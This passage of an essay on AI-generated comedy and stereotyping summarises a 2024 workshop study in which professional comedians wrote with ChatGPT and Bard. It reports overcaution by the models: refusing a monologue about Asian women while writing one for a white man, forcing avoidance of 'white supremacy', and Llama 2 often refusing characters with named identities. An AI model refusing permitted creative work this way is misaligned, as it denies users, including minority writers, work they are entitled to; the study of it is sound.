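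Satire depends on exaggeration, and comedy has always used types such as the miser and the boastful soldier. A miser whose meanness simply serves the plot is harmless enough, but attributing it to his being Jewish repeats an old slander. Whether a comic type is harmless often depends on who is telling the joke, to whom, and at whose expense, and a model given only a short prompt may have none of this information.

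Sidney's defence applies to a single story, but not to a model's tendency to give most of its villains the same background. A developer can therefore let the model write almost any villain a user requests and still measure which groups its villains belong to when the user doesn't specify.

Comedians have described what happens when developers restrict individual stories instead. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 20 professional comedians at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and later online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience. Many found the results bland, and one compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

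Their more serious complaint was that moderation meant to prevent offence removed minority perspectives and made it harder for members of minorities to joke about their own lives. A woman who asked for a comic monologue about Asian women got a statement about respect and inclusion instead, while another participant who asked for one from a white man's point of view got it. A comedian who wanted to write about white supremacy had to avoid the term, and said that people of colour would have this problem more often because such subjects matter more to them.

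The study is small, and all the participants already used AI in their work. The researchers had also predicted complaints about bias and censorship and asked about both, which may have encouraged such complaints. Still, Llama 2's frequent refusals to write about characters with a named identity are consistent with the complaints, and the comedians could show their prompts and the responses. The models date from 2023, so the complaints may not apply to current ones.

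Several participants argued that writers already moderate themselves and could discard anything offensive. One wanted performers to control the filters. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that communities could agree on values and acceptable language for their own models, which again raises the question of who speaks for a community.

Better models wouldn't remove every objection either. Some of the comedians wanted more Black and Indian voices in the training data because the models imitated them poorly. Another asked whether an AI should be able to reproduce a Black comic's voice completely, since that could amount to cultural appropriation. The Native Canadian writers who asked Anne Cameron to move over had a similar concern. Even a perfectly accurate imitation might take work and attention from the people it imitates.
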